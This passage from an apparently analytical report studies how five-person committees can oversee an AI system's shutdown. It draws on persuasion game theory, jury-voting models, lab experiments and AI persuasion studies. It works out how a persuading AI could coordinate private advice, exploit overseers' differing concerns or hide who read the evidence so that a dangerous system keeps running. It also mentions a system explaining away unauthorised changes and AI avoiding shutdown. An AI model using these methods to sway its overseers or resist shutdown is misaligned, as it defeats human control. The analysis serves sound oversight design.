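The last column depends on pivotal votes. A vote is pivotal if it decides the outcome, given how everyone else votes. A rational voter considers only the cases in which their vote is pivotal, so a persuader can influence them by making those cases rare and reassuring. The design below adapts Bardhi and Guo's two-voter example to five overseers under the majority-stops rule. The persuader privately advises each overseer to vote "run" or "stop".

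| Overseers advised to vote "run" | How often, if the system is safe | How often, if it is dangerous | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 98.99% | 98.99% | Runs |
| Three, chosen at random | 1% | 0.01% | Runs |
| Two, chosen at random | 0.01% | 1% | Halts |

An overseer advised to vote "run" can change the outcome only if exactly two others received the same advice. That happens 100 times as often when the system is safe, so the overseer can be 99% sure of safety whenever the vote matters. An overseer advised to vote "stop" can change the outcome only if exactly two others were advised to vote "run", and in that case the system is almost always dangerous. Everyone therefore has good reason to follow the advice, and a dangerous system keeps running 99% of the time. The persuader can push that figure as close to 100% as it likes by making the second and third rows rarer still.

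This doesn't work under the any-one-stops rule, where a vote to run affects the result only when all the other overseers vote to run. The persuader wants them all to vote that way as often as possible, but if it recommends running dangerous systems too often, the overseers will stop finding its recommendation convincing.

The result is a serious objection to the two-objection rule, which did well when overseers erred independently. But it is better evidence of what a rule can permit than of what a real committee would do. An overseer advised to vote "run" in this example is only about 50% sure that the system is safe. Someone who voted on that belief, without considering the cases where their vote would decide the outcome, would vote to stop. If all five did so, the system would halt under every rule.

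Comparing messages would also expose the scheme. If five overseers discovered that they had all been advised to vote "run", they would realise that the advice was uninformative. Bardhi and Guo note that voters might still follow their private advice after a discussion, but that sharing the advice honestly is also an equilibrium if the voters would then agree on what to do. The overseers in this example would always agree after sharing honestly, and would halt the system at more than 99% of reviews. A company that requires two objections could therefore gain a lot by letting overseers compare everything the system has told them.

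Wang also studied private evidence, but in his model each voter sees a separate, independent result from the same test, so the persuader cannot coordinate the messages. Private evidence then never helps the persuader and may hurt it, because in some equilibria too many voters ignore the evidence and reject the project. The danger of private channels therefore depends on whether the persuader can coordinate its messages across them.

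Demanding more tests does not help in Wang's model either. If everyone must see five results instead of one, the persuader makes each test less informative and wins approval just as often. A company that asks for more tests but lets the AI system design them might therefore gain nothing.

### Overseers with different concerns

Vetoes are more powerful when overseers care about different things. Suppose five overseers each have a separate concern with an independent 50% chance of being satisfied, and each must be 90% sure that their own concern is satisfied before approving. If each overseer sees evidence only about their own concern, the persuader has to solve the one-overseer problem five times. All five approve only 5.3% of the time (0.556⁵), compared with 55.6% when they all share one concern. Much of this caution is justified because all five concerns are satisfied only 3.1% of the time.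 But the rule also halts most systems that would satisfy four of the five overseers.

Between these extremes, satisfying one concern makes it more likely that the others are satisfied too. Bardhi and Guo found that a persuader may then give the strictest voters perfect information. In one of their examples, three voters each need to be about 98% sure before approving. The strictest learns whether their concern is satisfied. The persuader advises the other two to approve 61% and 64% of the time even when their own concerns are not satisfied. They follow this advice because the strictest voter's approval is strong evidence that their concerns are satisfied too.

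The voters get perfect information only if everyone can see how every test works. If voters knew only the design of their own test, the persuader would secretly add a small error to the strictest voter's test. This suggests that a company should show the whole committee how each overseer's evidence was produced.

Limiting each voter's evidence to their own concern also stops the persuader from guaranteeing approval under rules that require less than unanimity. To guarantee it, the persuader would need enough voters to approve whether or not their own concerns are satisfied. But a voter who is told to approve in either case learns nothing from the recommendation, and so has no reason to follow it. Bardhi and Guo found that under these rules all voters do better when each one's evidence is about their own concern than when it depends on everyone's concerns.

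A persuader can also exploit differences in what overseers care about when they all see the same evidence. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2020) gives an example in which a candidate holds one of three equally likely positions, and each of three voters likes a different one. A voter gets 1 if the candidate wins with the position they like, −1 if the candidate wins with another, and −1/4 if the rival wins. The persuader knows the candidate's position and truthfully announces one that the candidate does not hold.

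If the announcement rules out the third position, each of the first two voters sees an even chance of 1 or −1. The average, zero, is better than −1/4, so both vote for the candidate. Whatever the candidate's true position, the candidate gets two votes out of three. Under unanimity the candidate could never win, because each voter would need at least a 37.5% chance of their preferred position, and three such chances add up to more than 100%. An AI system that benefits one department at the expense of two others could use the same method to survive a majority vote.

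### When reading the evidence takes effort

In Bardhi and Guo's model, adding a voter whose approval is required never helps the persuader. Caillaud and Tirole's *Consensus building* (2007) reaches a different conclusion by assuming that studying the evidence takes effort. A committee member gains *G* from a good project and loses *L* from a bad one. The member can read a report that reveals which it is, but the effort lowers their payoff by *c*. Only the persuader can supply the report.

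Let *p* be the member's initial belief that the project is good. Rejecting it is worth nothing, approving it unread is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*, and reading the report and approving only a good project is worth *pG* − *c*. Comparing these values gives three thresholds, which the table shows for *G* = 1, *L* = 9 and *c* = 0.48.

| Initial belief that the project is good | Caillaud and Tirole's term | Behaviour |
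|---|---|---|
| Below *c*/*G* (48%) | Hard-core opponent | Rejects without reading |
| From there to *L*/(*G* + *L*) (90%) | Mellow opponent | Reads if given the report, otherwise rejects |
| From there to 1 − *c*/*L* (about 95%) | Moderate ally | Reads if given the report, otherwise approves |
| Above that | Champion | Approves without reading |

Suppose one overseer worries only about damage to the company's network and thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI system is safe. Another worries about both the network and customer data, and puts the chance at 46%. If the second overseer decided alone, they would refuse to read the report, and the system would never run. If both have a veto, the persuader can give the report to the first. When that overseer reads it and approves, the network is safe, and the second overseer's confidence rises to 92% (0.46/0.50), which is enough to approve without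 reading anything.

Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade. In this example, adding a second veto holder raises the chance that the system runs from zero to 50%. The sceptic is not making a mistake, because they do better on average than if the system never ran, even though customer data is at risk in 4% of all cases and the loss is nine times the gain.

The same can happen when members are chosen at random. Suppose half the candidates are mellow opponents, who are willing to read the report, and half are hard-core opponents, who are not but would follow a mellow opponent's lead. A single member chosen at random will be mellow half the time, but a pair will include at least one mellow opponent three-quarters of the time. The two-person committee therefore approves projects 50% more often, even though both members have a veto.

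Bardhi and Guo attribute the difference between their result and Caillaud and Tirole's to the effort of investigating. Bardhi and Guo's voters can absorb any evidence without effort, so a persuader never needs one voter to read on another's behalf. Overseers who must read thousands of pages of logs are probably more like Caillaud and Tirole's committee.

A cascade also has to start with a member whose approval would inform the others. A champion's approval would not, because everyone knows that a champion would approve without investigating. If the members' interests are independent, no member's approval would inform the others, so no cascade can start. In larger committees, the persuader's best target is often the most favourable member who is still willing to investigate and whose approval would convince the others, rather than the strictest or keenest member.

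The persuader can do even better by hiding who has read the report. Suppose two overseers have identical interests and each thinks there is a 50% chance that the system is safe. With the values in the table, the persuader can secretly ask one of them, chosen at random, to read the report 16 times out of 17, and ask nobody the other time. An overseer who isn't asked thinks the other has probably read the report, and approves. Both overseers therefore approve one dangerous system in 17 without either having read the report. Caillaud and Tirole point out that this scheme fails if the members tell each other before the vote whether they were asked to investigate. Requiring each overseer to record what they read would also prevent it.

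### When overseers can check for themselves

The ability to investigate can protect overseers even if they never use it. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025) models a lobbyist who provides public evidence to a committee, whose members can then privately pay for more. Suppose an overseer would approve a system at 90% confidence that it is safe, but would keep checking until 95% sure. The persuader prefers to provide the extra evidence itself, since an independent check might go against it. A dangerous system then gets through one time in 19 instead of one in nine.

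Akkar proved that letting the most demanding member decide alone does at least as well as any voting rule. Good policies always pass, bad ones pass as rarely as possible, and no member has to investigate. But he assumes that the committee settles on the equilibrium the lobbyist likes best, in which members expect their colleagues not to investigate once they have all seen enough evidence to satisfy the most demanding member. If they expected their colleagues to investigate, other outcomes would be possible.

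Even if one strict overseer is enough, one reason to give others a veto is that the company may not know in advance who will be strictest. Li and Xu (2024), in *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent*, studied a persuader who does not know how willing each member is to approve, and found that only the least willing member matters. Suppose the confidence each overseer requires is equally likely to be anywhere from 80% to 100%. A single overseer requires 90% on average, while the strictest of five requires about 97%, so adding overseers helps under the any-one-stops rule.

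Making checks easier can also backfire. In the model of *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025), where providing public information can be a burden for the persuader, the persuader provides less of it when verification becomes easier. The receivers' additional checks do not make up for the lost information. A company that gives its overseers better monitoring tools should therefore keep requiring the same disclosures from the system.

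### How well the assumptions fit an AI system

The commitment assumption fits least well. It is reasonable for a fixed set of safety tests with known error rates, including tests that an AI system helped design before anyone ran them. But it does not fit a system that finds out what went wrong and then decides how to explain it, like the one that gave its five overseers an explanation for unauthorised changes.

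Without commitment, rational overseers are harder to persuade. Wang notes that if voters could see the result but not how it was produced, the persuader would always report a favourable one, and the voters would ignore it. Li and Xu consider a persuader who commits to a test but can lie about the result. The test is credible only if the persuader would rather abandon the project after a bad result, and an AI system that always tries to keep running would not. Castiglioni and colleagues mention reputation as a possible substitute for formal commitment. An AI system that reports every week might protect its credibility, but it would have less reason to do so if it needed only one more week.

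In the models of Bardhi and Guo and of Wang, voters also have only the information the persuader provides. That may be roughly true of overseers who rely on the system's own summaries, but not of those with separate logs or monitoring. Overseers with private information face a further problem in deciding how to vote. An information gap can matter even without a biased persuader. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the AI system and a perfectly rational human share the same goals, but the system sometimes still avoids shutdown because it has information the human lacks. Limited communication between them can even make the system defer to the human less.

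According to Kamenica (2019), the people being persuaded in this literature understand how the information was generated and update their beliefs rationally. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an economist connects the theory to persuasive AI but doubts that anyone could list all the possible states of the world in most real cases. Without such a list, an overseer can't calculate how much a clearance is worth.

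Real overseers could do better or worse than the one-in-nine figure. An overseer who believed every clearance would let every dangerous system run if the test cleared them all, while one who distrusted the system entirely would let none run. If overseers differ this way, the least trusting one decides under the any-one-stops rule. Under the majority-stops rule, a persuader facing five overseers can ignore the two least trusting.

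## How holding a veto changes the way people vote

Game theorists call a vote sincere if it follows the voter's own evidence, regardless of the voting rule. The calculations for overseers who judge independently assumed sincere votes. A veto makes that assumption doubtful, because an overseer who can stop the system alone has reason to consider why no other overseer wants to.

### The most pessimistic overseer decides

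If each of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air, one might do it even though the other nineteen had decided that it would do more harm than good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this pattern the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the one with the most extreme estimate of an action's value decides for everybody. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased, because each person's estimate contains some random error, and the larger the group, the further its most extreme estimate is likely to be from the truth.

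The unilateralist's curse also applies when any member of a group can block something that needs everyone's cooperation. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the Norse god Baldr, whom the ruler of the underworld agrees to release if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he stays dead. Under the any-one-stops rule, the most pessimistic overseer likewise decides whether the system keeps running. Under the all-must-stop rule, the most optimistic overseer decides, since the system keeps running if just one overseer declines to object.

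In the model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table applies this to systems that are all worth running, with overseers who object whenever they estimate that a system does more harm than good.

| True value of the system | One overseer halts it | Any of five halts it | Any of 20 halts it |
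|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 11% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

The extra shutdowns mostly affect systems whose value is small compared with the overseers' uncertainty, so the losses are smaller than one might expect from the percentages. Under the majority-stops rule, five overseers would halt a system with a value of 1 only 3% of the time.

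Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity": people who can act or block alone should do so less often, enough that the unilateralist's curse would disappear if everyone did the same. One way is to share information first, though people often still disagree afterwards. Another is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide, for example by majority vote, which comes close to the best possible result in their five-person model. For overseers, letting the group decide would mean giving up the rule that any one of them can shut the system down.

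The third way keeps the veto but asks each person to discount their own judgement. Experienced bidders do this at auctions, because the winner is usually whoever overestimated the item's value most. An overseer would ask how bad the system is likely to be if they are the most pessimistic of the group and everyone else would let it run. Bostrom and colleagues work out the discount for a case in which true values average zero and vary as much as the errors in people's estimates. Each person should act alone only if their estimate is at least 0.54 in a group of two, or 1 in a group of four. For vetoes the signs are reversed, so each of four overseers should veto a system only if they estimate its value at less than −1.

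With this discount, four overseers would wrongly halt a system with a true value of 1 about 9% of the time instead of 50%. But they would leave a system with a true value of −1 running one time in 16, compared with about one in 1,600 if they voted sincerely. The calculation treats benefits and harms as equally large and equally likely. If the worst harms are much larger than the benefits, the right discount is smaller.

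Conformity can also silence people who are right. Bostrom and colleagues consider Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that we may remember the successes of such people better than their failures, but they accept that conformity will make matters worse if a group already discourages its members from acting alone. Overseers whose employer wants the system to run could easily be such a group.

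*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the unilateralist's curse affects people who take their own estimates at face value, not everyone who can act alone. Rational people largely avoid it, but a group of rational veto holders has a different problem.

### Why a doubter might approve

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that people who hold a veto can discount their own evidence so much that the veto fails to serve its purpose. They studied juries that convict only if every juror votes guilty. Their mathematics applies to overseers if convicting means letting the system run, a vote to acquit is an overseer's objection, an innocent defendant is a dangerous system, and a guilty defendant is a safe one.

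Half of the systems are dangerous. Each overseer privately sees either a warning or a reassurance, which is correct with probability *p*. The overseers share a threshold of doubt, *q*, and want a system to run only if the chance that it is safe is above *q*. They vote at the same time, without talking to one another.

Suppose there are five overseers, *p* is 0.7, and one overseer sees a warning. On that evidence alone, the system has a 30% chance of being safe. But an objection changes the outcome only if the other four vote to run. If those four are voting sincerely, they have all seen reassurances, and four reassurances against one warning make the system 93% likely to be safe. Even an overseer whose threshold of doubt is 0.9 should therefore ignore the warning and vote to run.

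If everyone reasoned like this, nobody would ever object. Approval would then carry no information, and an overseer with a warning should go back to trusting it. The equilibrium lies in between. Overseers with a reassurance always vote to run, and those with a warning do so with some probability *h*. Let *a* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*h* be the chance that an overseer votes to run a safe system, and *b* = (1 − *p*) + *ph* the chance that they vote to run a dangerous one. An overseer with a warning is indifferent between the two votes when:

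((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*a* / *b*)ⁿ⁻¹ = *q* / (1 − *q*)

The left side is the odds that the system is safe, given one warning and *n* − 1 approvals. The right side is the odds that the overseer requires. Çelebi and Penczynski (2023), in *Strategic Thinking in Jury Decisions*, give the solution as:

*h* = (*Kp* − (1 − *p*)) / (*p* − *K*(1 − *p*)), where *K*ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) / (*qp*)

For five overseers with *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.5, *h* is 58%, so more than half of the warnings do not lead to objections. Voting against one's own evidence for this kind of reason is called strategic voting. The table compares sincere and strategic voting for five overseers, and the results for the other two rules use the same method.

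| Rule and type of voting | Missed, *q* = 0.5 | False, *q* = 0.5 | Missed, *q* = 0.9 | False, *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-one-stops, sincere | 0.24% | 83% | 0.24% | 83% |
| Any-one-stops, strategic | 18% | 49% | 0.4% | 81% |
| Two objections, strategic | 11% | 36% | 3.1% | 47% |
| Majority-stops, strategic | 16% | 16% | 1.0% | 90% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the majority-stops rule has lower rates of both errors than the any-one-stops rule. This result made Feddersen and Pesendorfer's paper on juries famous. In a jury, it means that requiring a unanimous vote to convict, which is meant to protect innocent defendants, leads to more of them being convicted than majority rule does.

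At a threshold of 0.9, the comparison between those two rules reverses. Under the majority-stops rule, a vote matters only when the other four are evenly split, and a single reassurance then isn't enough for an overseer who needs to be 90% sure the system is safe. Overseers with a reassurance would still vote to stop about 65% of the time, so the committee halts most safe systems, yet it misses more of the dangerous ones than it would under the any-one-stops rule. The any-one-stops rule suits these cautious overseers better, and they vote almost sincerely under it. The two-objection rule suits them best if a missed shutdown is nine times as bad as a false one.

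The advantage of vetoes for cautious overseers disappears in very large committees. Under the majority-stops rule, both errors approach zero as the committee grows. Under the any-one-stops rule, *h* rises towards 1, and the average number of people who object settles at a fixed level however many are voting. With *w* = ln(*qp* / ((1 − *q*)(1 − *p*))), the limits are:

missed = exp(−*pw* / (2*p* − 1))

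false = 1 − exp(−(1 − *p*)*w* / (2*p* − 1))

With *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.5, a dangerous system draws an average of about 1.5 objections and a safe one about 0.6. At these values, 23% of dangerous systems draw no objections, and 47% of safe ones draw at least one. Raising the threshold, *q*, to 0.9 changes these shares to about 0.5% and 90%.

These overseers raise false alarms about 30% of safe systems, compared with 2% in the example of the company's network-management system. In that example, one review in 1,000 involves real danger, and overseers start voting strategically when they think a missed shutdown is less than 3,250 times as bad as a false one. Below that same threshold, halting on a lone objection is no longer worthwhile. If the overseers think a missed shutdown is 1,000 times as bad, they will hold back about 15% of their warnings. Missed shutdowns then rise from 0.24% to 1.1%,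 while false ones fall from 9.6% to 8.2%. So overseers who think the any-one-stops rule is too strict will partly undo it by objecting less often.

All of this depends on the other overseers' approval being good evidence of safety. Suppose the overseer with a warning thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a dangerous system would have persuaded all four colleagues to approve it, whatever they had seen. In the example with *p* = 0.7, four approvals and one warning then make the system only 49% likely to be safe, instead of 93%. With a threshold of 0.5, the overseer should object. Even a modest suspicion of persuasion can justify trusting one's own judgement. An overseer who does not suspect it may approve a dangerous system by treating four persuaded colleagues as four independent witnesses.

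### Talking first or trying again

Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replied that real juries differ from this model in two ways. Jurors talk before they vote, and if they can't agree, the result is a mistrial rather than an acquittal. In an earlier version, Coughlan analysed the two differences separately and found conditions under which each makes sincere voting an equilibrium. When jurors vote sincerely in these equilibria, requiring unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule.

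For overseers, the equivalent of a mistrial would be to keep the system paused after a split vote until a new panel had reviewed it. The system would run only if all five voted to run it, and shut down for good only if all five voted to stop it. An overseer with a warning would lose little by objecting, because if the other four were right, a later panel would probably approve the system. With *p* = 0.7, *q* = 0.5 and no penalty for extra reviews, sincere voting is an equilibrium, and the chance of each type of error falls to 1.4%.

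But five such overseers all agree only 17% of the time, so the company would need about six panels on average, each with fresh evidence. If each review took a week, a safe system would wait about six weeks for a decision. The more harm these delays do, the more reason an overseer who sees a warning sign has to vote with the others.

An easier option is to let the overseers talk before they vote. Suppose the five of them hold a straw poll in which each reports their warning or reassurance. If they all have the same threshold of doubt, they have no reason to lie, and after the poll they all want the same outcome. They then vote unanimously, so the formal rule makes no difference. They will halt the system on three or more warnings if their threshold is 0.5, and on two or more if it is 0.9.

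Overseers can stop reporting honestly if their thresholds differ. Suppose four overseers need to be 90% sure that the system is safe and the fifth needs to be 95% sure. If one overseer sees a warning and the other four see reassurances, the system is 93% likely to be safe, which is enough for the four but not for the fifth. One of the four who sees a warning can reason that reporting it matters only if everyone else saw a reassurance, since another reported warning would stop the system anyway. In that case the overseer wants the system to run, and so keeps quiet. Appointing one especially strict overseer could therefore lead the others to hide their doubts.

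Coughlan showed that in the standard jury model, members who might disagree after pooling their information won't all report it honestly. In *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013) used a different model, which takes into account how consistent the members' information is, and found that members can report honestly despite some disagreement.

### Juries in the laboratory

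These theories are hard to test on real juries because nobody knows for certain which defendants were guilty or what each juror privately believed. Experimenters instead pick one of two urns, privately show each player a ball from it, and pay everybody if the group names the right urn. Under the unanimity rule, the group chooses one particular urn only if every player votes for it. Below, that urn represents a safe system and the other a dangerous one, so a vote for the safe urn is a vote to run the system.

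Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested groups of three and six under majority and unanimity rules, with and without a straw poll. Each player received a private signal that was right 70% of the time. Under unanimity without a straw poll, players who had seen a warning cast 36% of their votes to run in groups of three and 48% in groups of six. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory predicts 31% and 65%.

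The players voted strategically, but vetoes did not cause the predicted harm. When running a system required a unanimous vote, groups of three ran 19% of the dangerous systems and groups of six ran 3%. The theory predicted 14% for groups of three and 19% for groups of six. Guarnaschelli and colleagues also found that fewer dangerous systems ran under unanimity than under majority voting.

The two findings are compatible because a dangerous system runs only if all six players vote to run it. If players with a warning vote to run the system 48% of the time instead of 65%, and players with a reassurance always vote to run it, the expected rate of missed shutdowns drops from 19% to about 7%. The same change raises the expected rate of false shutdowns from 48% to 64%. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could account for both the individual votes and the group results with a model called quantal response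 equilibrium, in which players respond to one another's strategies but sometimes make mistakes.

To study how players reasoned, Çelebi and Penczynski had 96 people play in pairs, with each pair acting as one juror, and asked them to write messages explaining their choices to their partners. In a presentation of the results, *Strategic Reasoning in Jury Decisions*, they classify 49% of the reasoning as sincere, 29% as strategic, and 21% as having no logic related to the task, such as "Turtles like red." One strategic player wrote, "I'd take red, because if anyone else takes blue it'll be blue anyway". An overseer who reasoned this way would approve the system and rely on a colleague to object.

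Players found strategic reasoning harder in larger groups. The share of random choices rose from 14% in groups of three to 28% in groups of six, and strategic reasoning became slightly less common. With independent signals, players who had seen a warning voted to run the system 32% of the time in groups of three, as theory predicts, but only 36% of the time in groups of six, where theory predicts 66%. As in the earlier experiment, larger groups let far fewer dangerous systems run, 2% compared with 16%.

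*An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts* (Anderson, Holt and colleagues, 2022) tested groups of 12. Players received signals about whether the system was safe, which were right 75% of the time. Each player received $4 for a correct decision, $2 if the group halted a safe system and nothing if it ran a dangerous one. To maximize expected earnings, a player should therefore run the system only if it is more than two-thirds likely to be safe. Some groups voted simultaneously, and others voted one player at a time in public. Under one rule a single objection halted the system, and under the other it took three.

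| Result | Simultaneous votes | Votes in turn |
|---|---|---|
| **One objection halts** | | |
| Players with a warning who voted to run (theory: 72%) | 19% | 56% |
| Dangerous systems that ran | 0 of 39 | 4 of 48 |
| Safe systems halted | 21 of 21 | 35 of 52 |
| **Three objections halt** | | |
| Players with a warning who voted to run (theory: 39%) | 15% | 35% |
| Dangerous systems that ran | 0 of 28 | 7 of 46 |
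| Safe systems halted | 30 of 32 | 18 of 54 |

When players voted simultaneously, most trusted their warnings, so the groups stopped every dangerous system and nearly every safe one. This result is much closer to the unilateralist's curse than to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction. Letting any one player stop a system was therefore useless here, but the groups were large and a quarter of their signals were wrong.

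Voting in turn made players much more willing to ignore a warning. Players copied those who had voted before them. In one round under the single-objection rule, eight of the 12 players had seen a warning, including the first four to vote, and all 12 voted to run a dangerous system. Voting in turn needn't change how people vote in theory, since Dekel and Piccione (2000) proved that any symmetric equilibrium of the simultaneous vote is also an equilibrium when people vote in turn.

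Anderson and colleagues also found that players learned more from running a dangerous system than from halting a safe one. After a round in which their group had run a dangerous system, players were 11 to 14 percentage points less likely to vote to run. Halting a safe system had no clear effect on their next vote. Running a dangerous system carried the larger penalty, and players always found out when they had done it. A real committee may take months to discover that it has left a dangerous system running, or may never find out what a system it halted would have done.

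### From players to overseers

The experiments show that voting rules can change how people use the same evidence, but the size of the change varies widely. At the same accuracy and threshold, the theory predicts a single share of ignored warnings, but the observed share ranged from 19% to 56% depending on whether players could see earlier votes. Feddersen himself, quoted in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, describes the theory as "an abstract mathematical model and not a claim about how people actually reason". He says that it leaves out deliberation and does not recommend abolishing unanimous verdicts.

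Some differences between players in experiments and overseers may matter less than they seem to. Players usually know exactly how reliable their signals are, and overseers never do. But in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, Li and Suzuki (2015) withheld this information from players and still found strategic voting. Oversight committees also keep the same members, while many experiments reshuffle groups after every round. According to Anderson and colleagues, Ali and colleagues (2008) compared standing groups with newly formed ones and found no difference in how people voted.

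Experience could make overseers more strategic than the players. Çelebi and Penczynski found more strategic reasoning when the task was simpler, and a five-person committee that meets weekly has time to learn when one vote decides the outcome. As a result, its members might hold back more warnings.

Professional overseers also care about how their own vote looks. An overseer who expects blame for stopping a profitable system may prefer to leave the objection to somebody else. *A rationale for unanimity in committees* models members who gain or lose from how they vote as well as from what the committee decides. In the model, majority rule lets each member hope that others will take responsibility, while unanimity makes them share it equally, which encourages them to report what they know. A laboratory experiment supported this prediction. The reasoning is strongest when every overseer has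 to vote yes in person, as under affirmative consent. Under a standing objection, overseers who stay silent can leave the first objector to take all the blame.

None of these experiments included a persuader with an interest in the outcome, so they can't show whether an overseer who had noticed a warning would be swayed by an AI system's explanation. They do suggest that a vote is a poor record of what an overseer has noticed. In the straw polls that Guarnaschelli and colleagues ran, about 90% of players reported their signals honestly, and when the poll wasn't tied, 83% of the later votes followed its result. A company could likewise ask each overseer to write down any warning before seeing the others' votes or hearing the system's explanation. However, the players all had the same payoffs, and overseers who disagree about how much doubt justifies a shutdown would have more reason to leave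 something out.

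## Experiments on persuasion and on switching machines off

Each rule's protection against a dangerous AI system depends on how often the system can talk one overseer out of objecting, and on whether the same argument works on several overseers at once. Since 2025, researchers have measured AI persuasion in tens of thousands of people, but almost always one person at a time. The evidence on errors that several people share comes mainly from older studies of flight crews, nurses and conformity.

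### How often an AI changes one person's mind

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with almost 77,000 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that averaged nine minutes. When the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible, they moved people 8.3 points further than a control group. Telling the models to use facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points.

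GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message. An overseer who only reads a system's report is therefore probably harder to persuade than one who questions it in a chat.

Training also made models more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would shift a person's opinion most, then sent the person that reply. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching the effect of one version of the far larger GPT-4o. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. An AI system that learns which explanations its overseers accept might likewise become more persuasive and less accurate without anyone intending it.

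A year later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Across four experiments, they recorded 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included the winners of an online persuasion tournament, canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The best performers could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

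| Persuader | Shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The table shows how often a system would stay on if five overseers all wanted to stop it and it had the same, independent chance of persuading each of them.

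| Chance of winning over each overseer | Any-one-stops | Majority-stops | All-must-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% (the most successful human group) | 0.5% | 22% | 87% |
| 48% (AI systems) | 2.5% | 46% | 96% |

Real overseers may be harder to persuade, because they have logs and a duty to read them. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, but was still more than five points.

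The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held an AI system to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. A company could impose similar limits on a system arguing against its own shutdown, though the system would still be as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

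Overseers can't count on noticing false claims during the conversation. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Someone therefore has to check the claims against other evidence before the vote.

Unlike some other research, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between AI systems and people. Results varied widely between studies, and models did better in conversations than with single messages. The pooled studies included models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 families, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues also tested newer ones, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

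Some comparisons also give AI an advantage in format. In an August 2025 experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots shifted opinions on immigration by 0.20 scale points, compared with 0.14 for a short video of a human advocate, but only the chatbots could answer objections. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that earlier research mostly covered public policy and people in Britain and the United States, and extends the tests to finance, health and India.

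### Decisions with money at stake

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct quiz answers, so their answers had consequences, like a shutdown vote and unlike an opinion in a survey. Each question had two possible answers. A persuader, either another participant or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

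Quiz takers working alone got 29.8% of the questions wrong, which happens to be close to the 30% of dangers that each overseer missed in the company's case. The error rate rose to 37.6% when a person argued for the wrong answer and to 44.9% when Claude did. The table shows how often five independent overseers with these error rates would leave a dangerous system running.

| Condition | Errors per person | Any-one-stops | Two objections | Majority-stops |
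|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persuader | 29.8% | 0.24% | 3.0% | 16% |
| A person argues for the wrong answer | 37.6% | 0.75% | 7.0% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet argues for the wrong answer | 44.9% | 1.8% | 13% | 41% |

Claude's arguments would make missed shutdowns almost eight times as common under the any-one-stops rule, but that rule would still miss far fewer dangerous systems than the other rules. Claude misled people more often than human persuaders did. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 was also better at arguing for wrong answers than the human persuaders in the first, though it had no clear overall advantage over them.

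Honest arguments helped the quiz takers, who got only 17.6% of the questions wrong when Claude argued for the right answer. If overseers judged safe systems with the same error rates, an honest explanation would reduce false shutdowns under the any-one-stops rule from 83% of reviews to 62%. A company that forbids its overseers to hear the system's explanation therefore loses this benefit whenever the system is honest.

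AI systems can also persuade people to give money to charity. In the last of their four experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues let participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, while a conversation with canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence.

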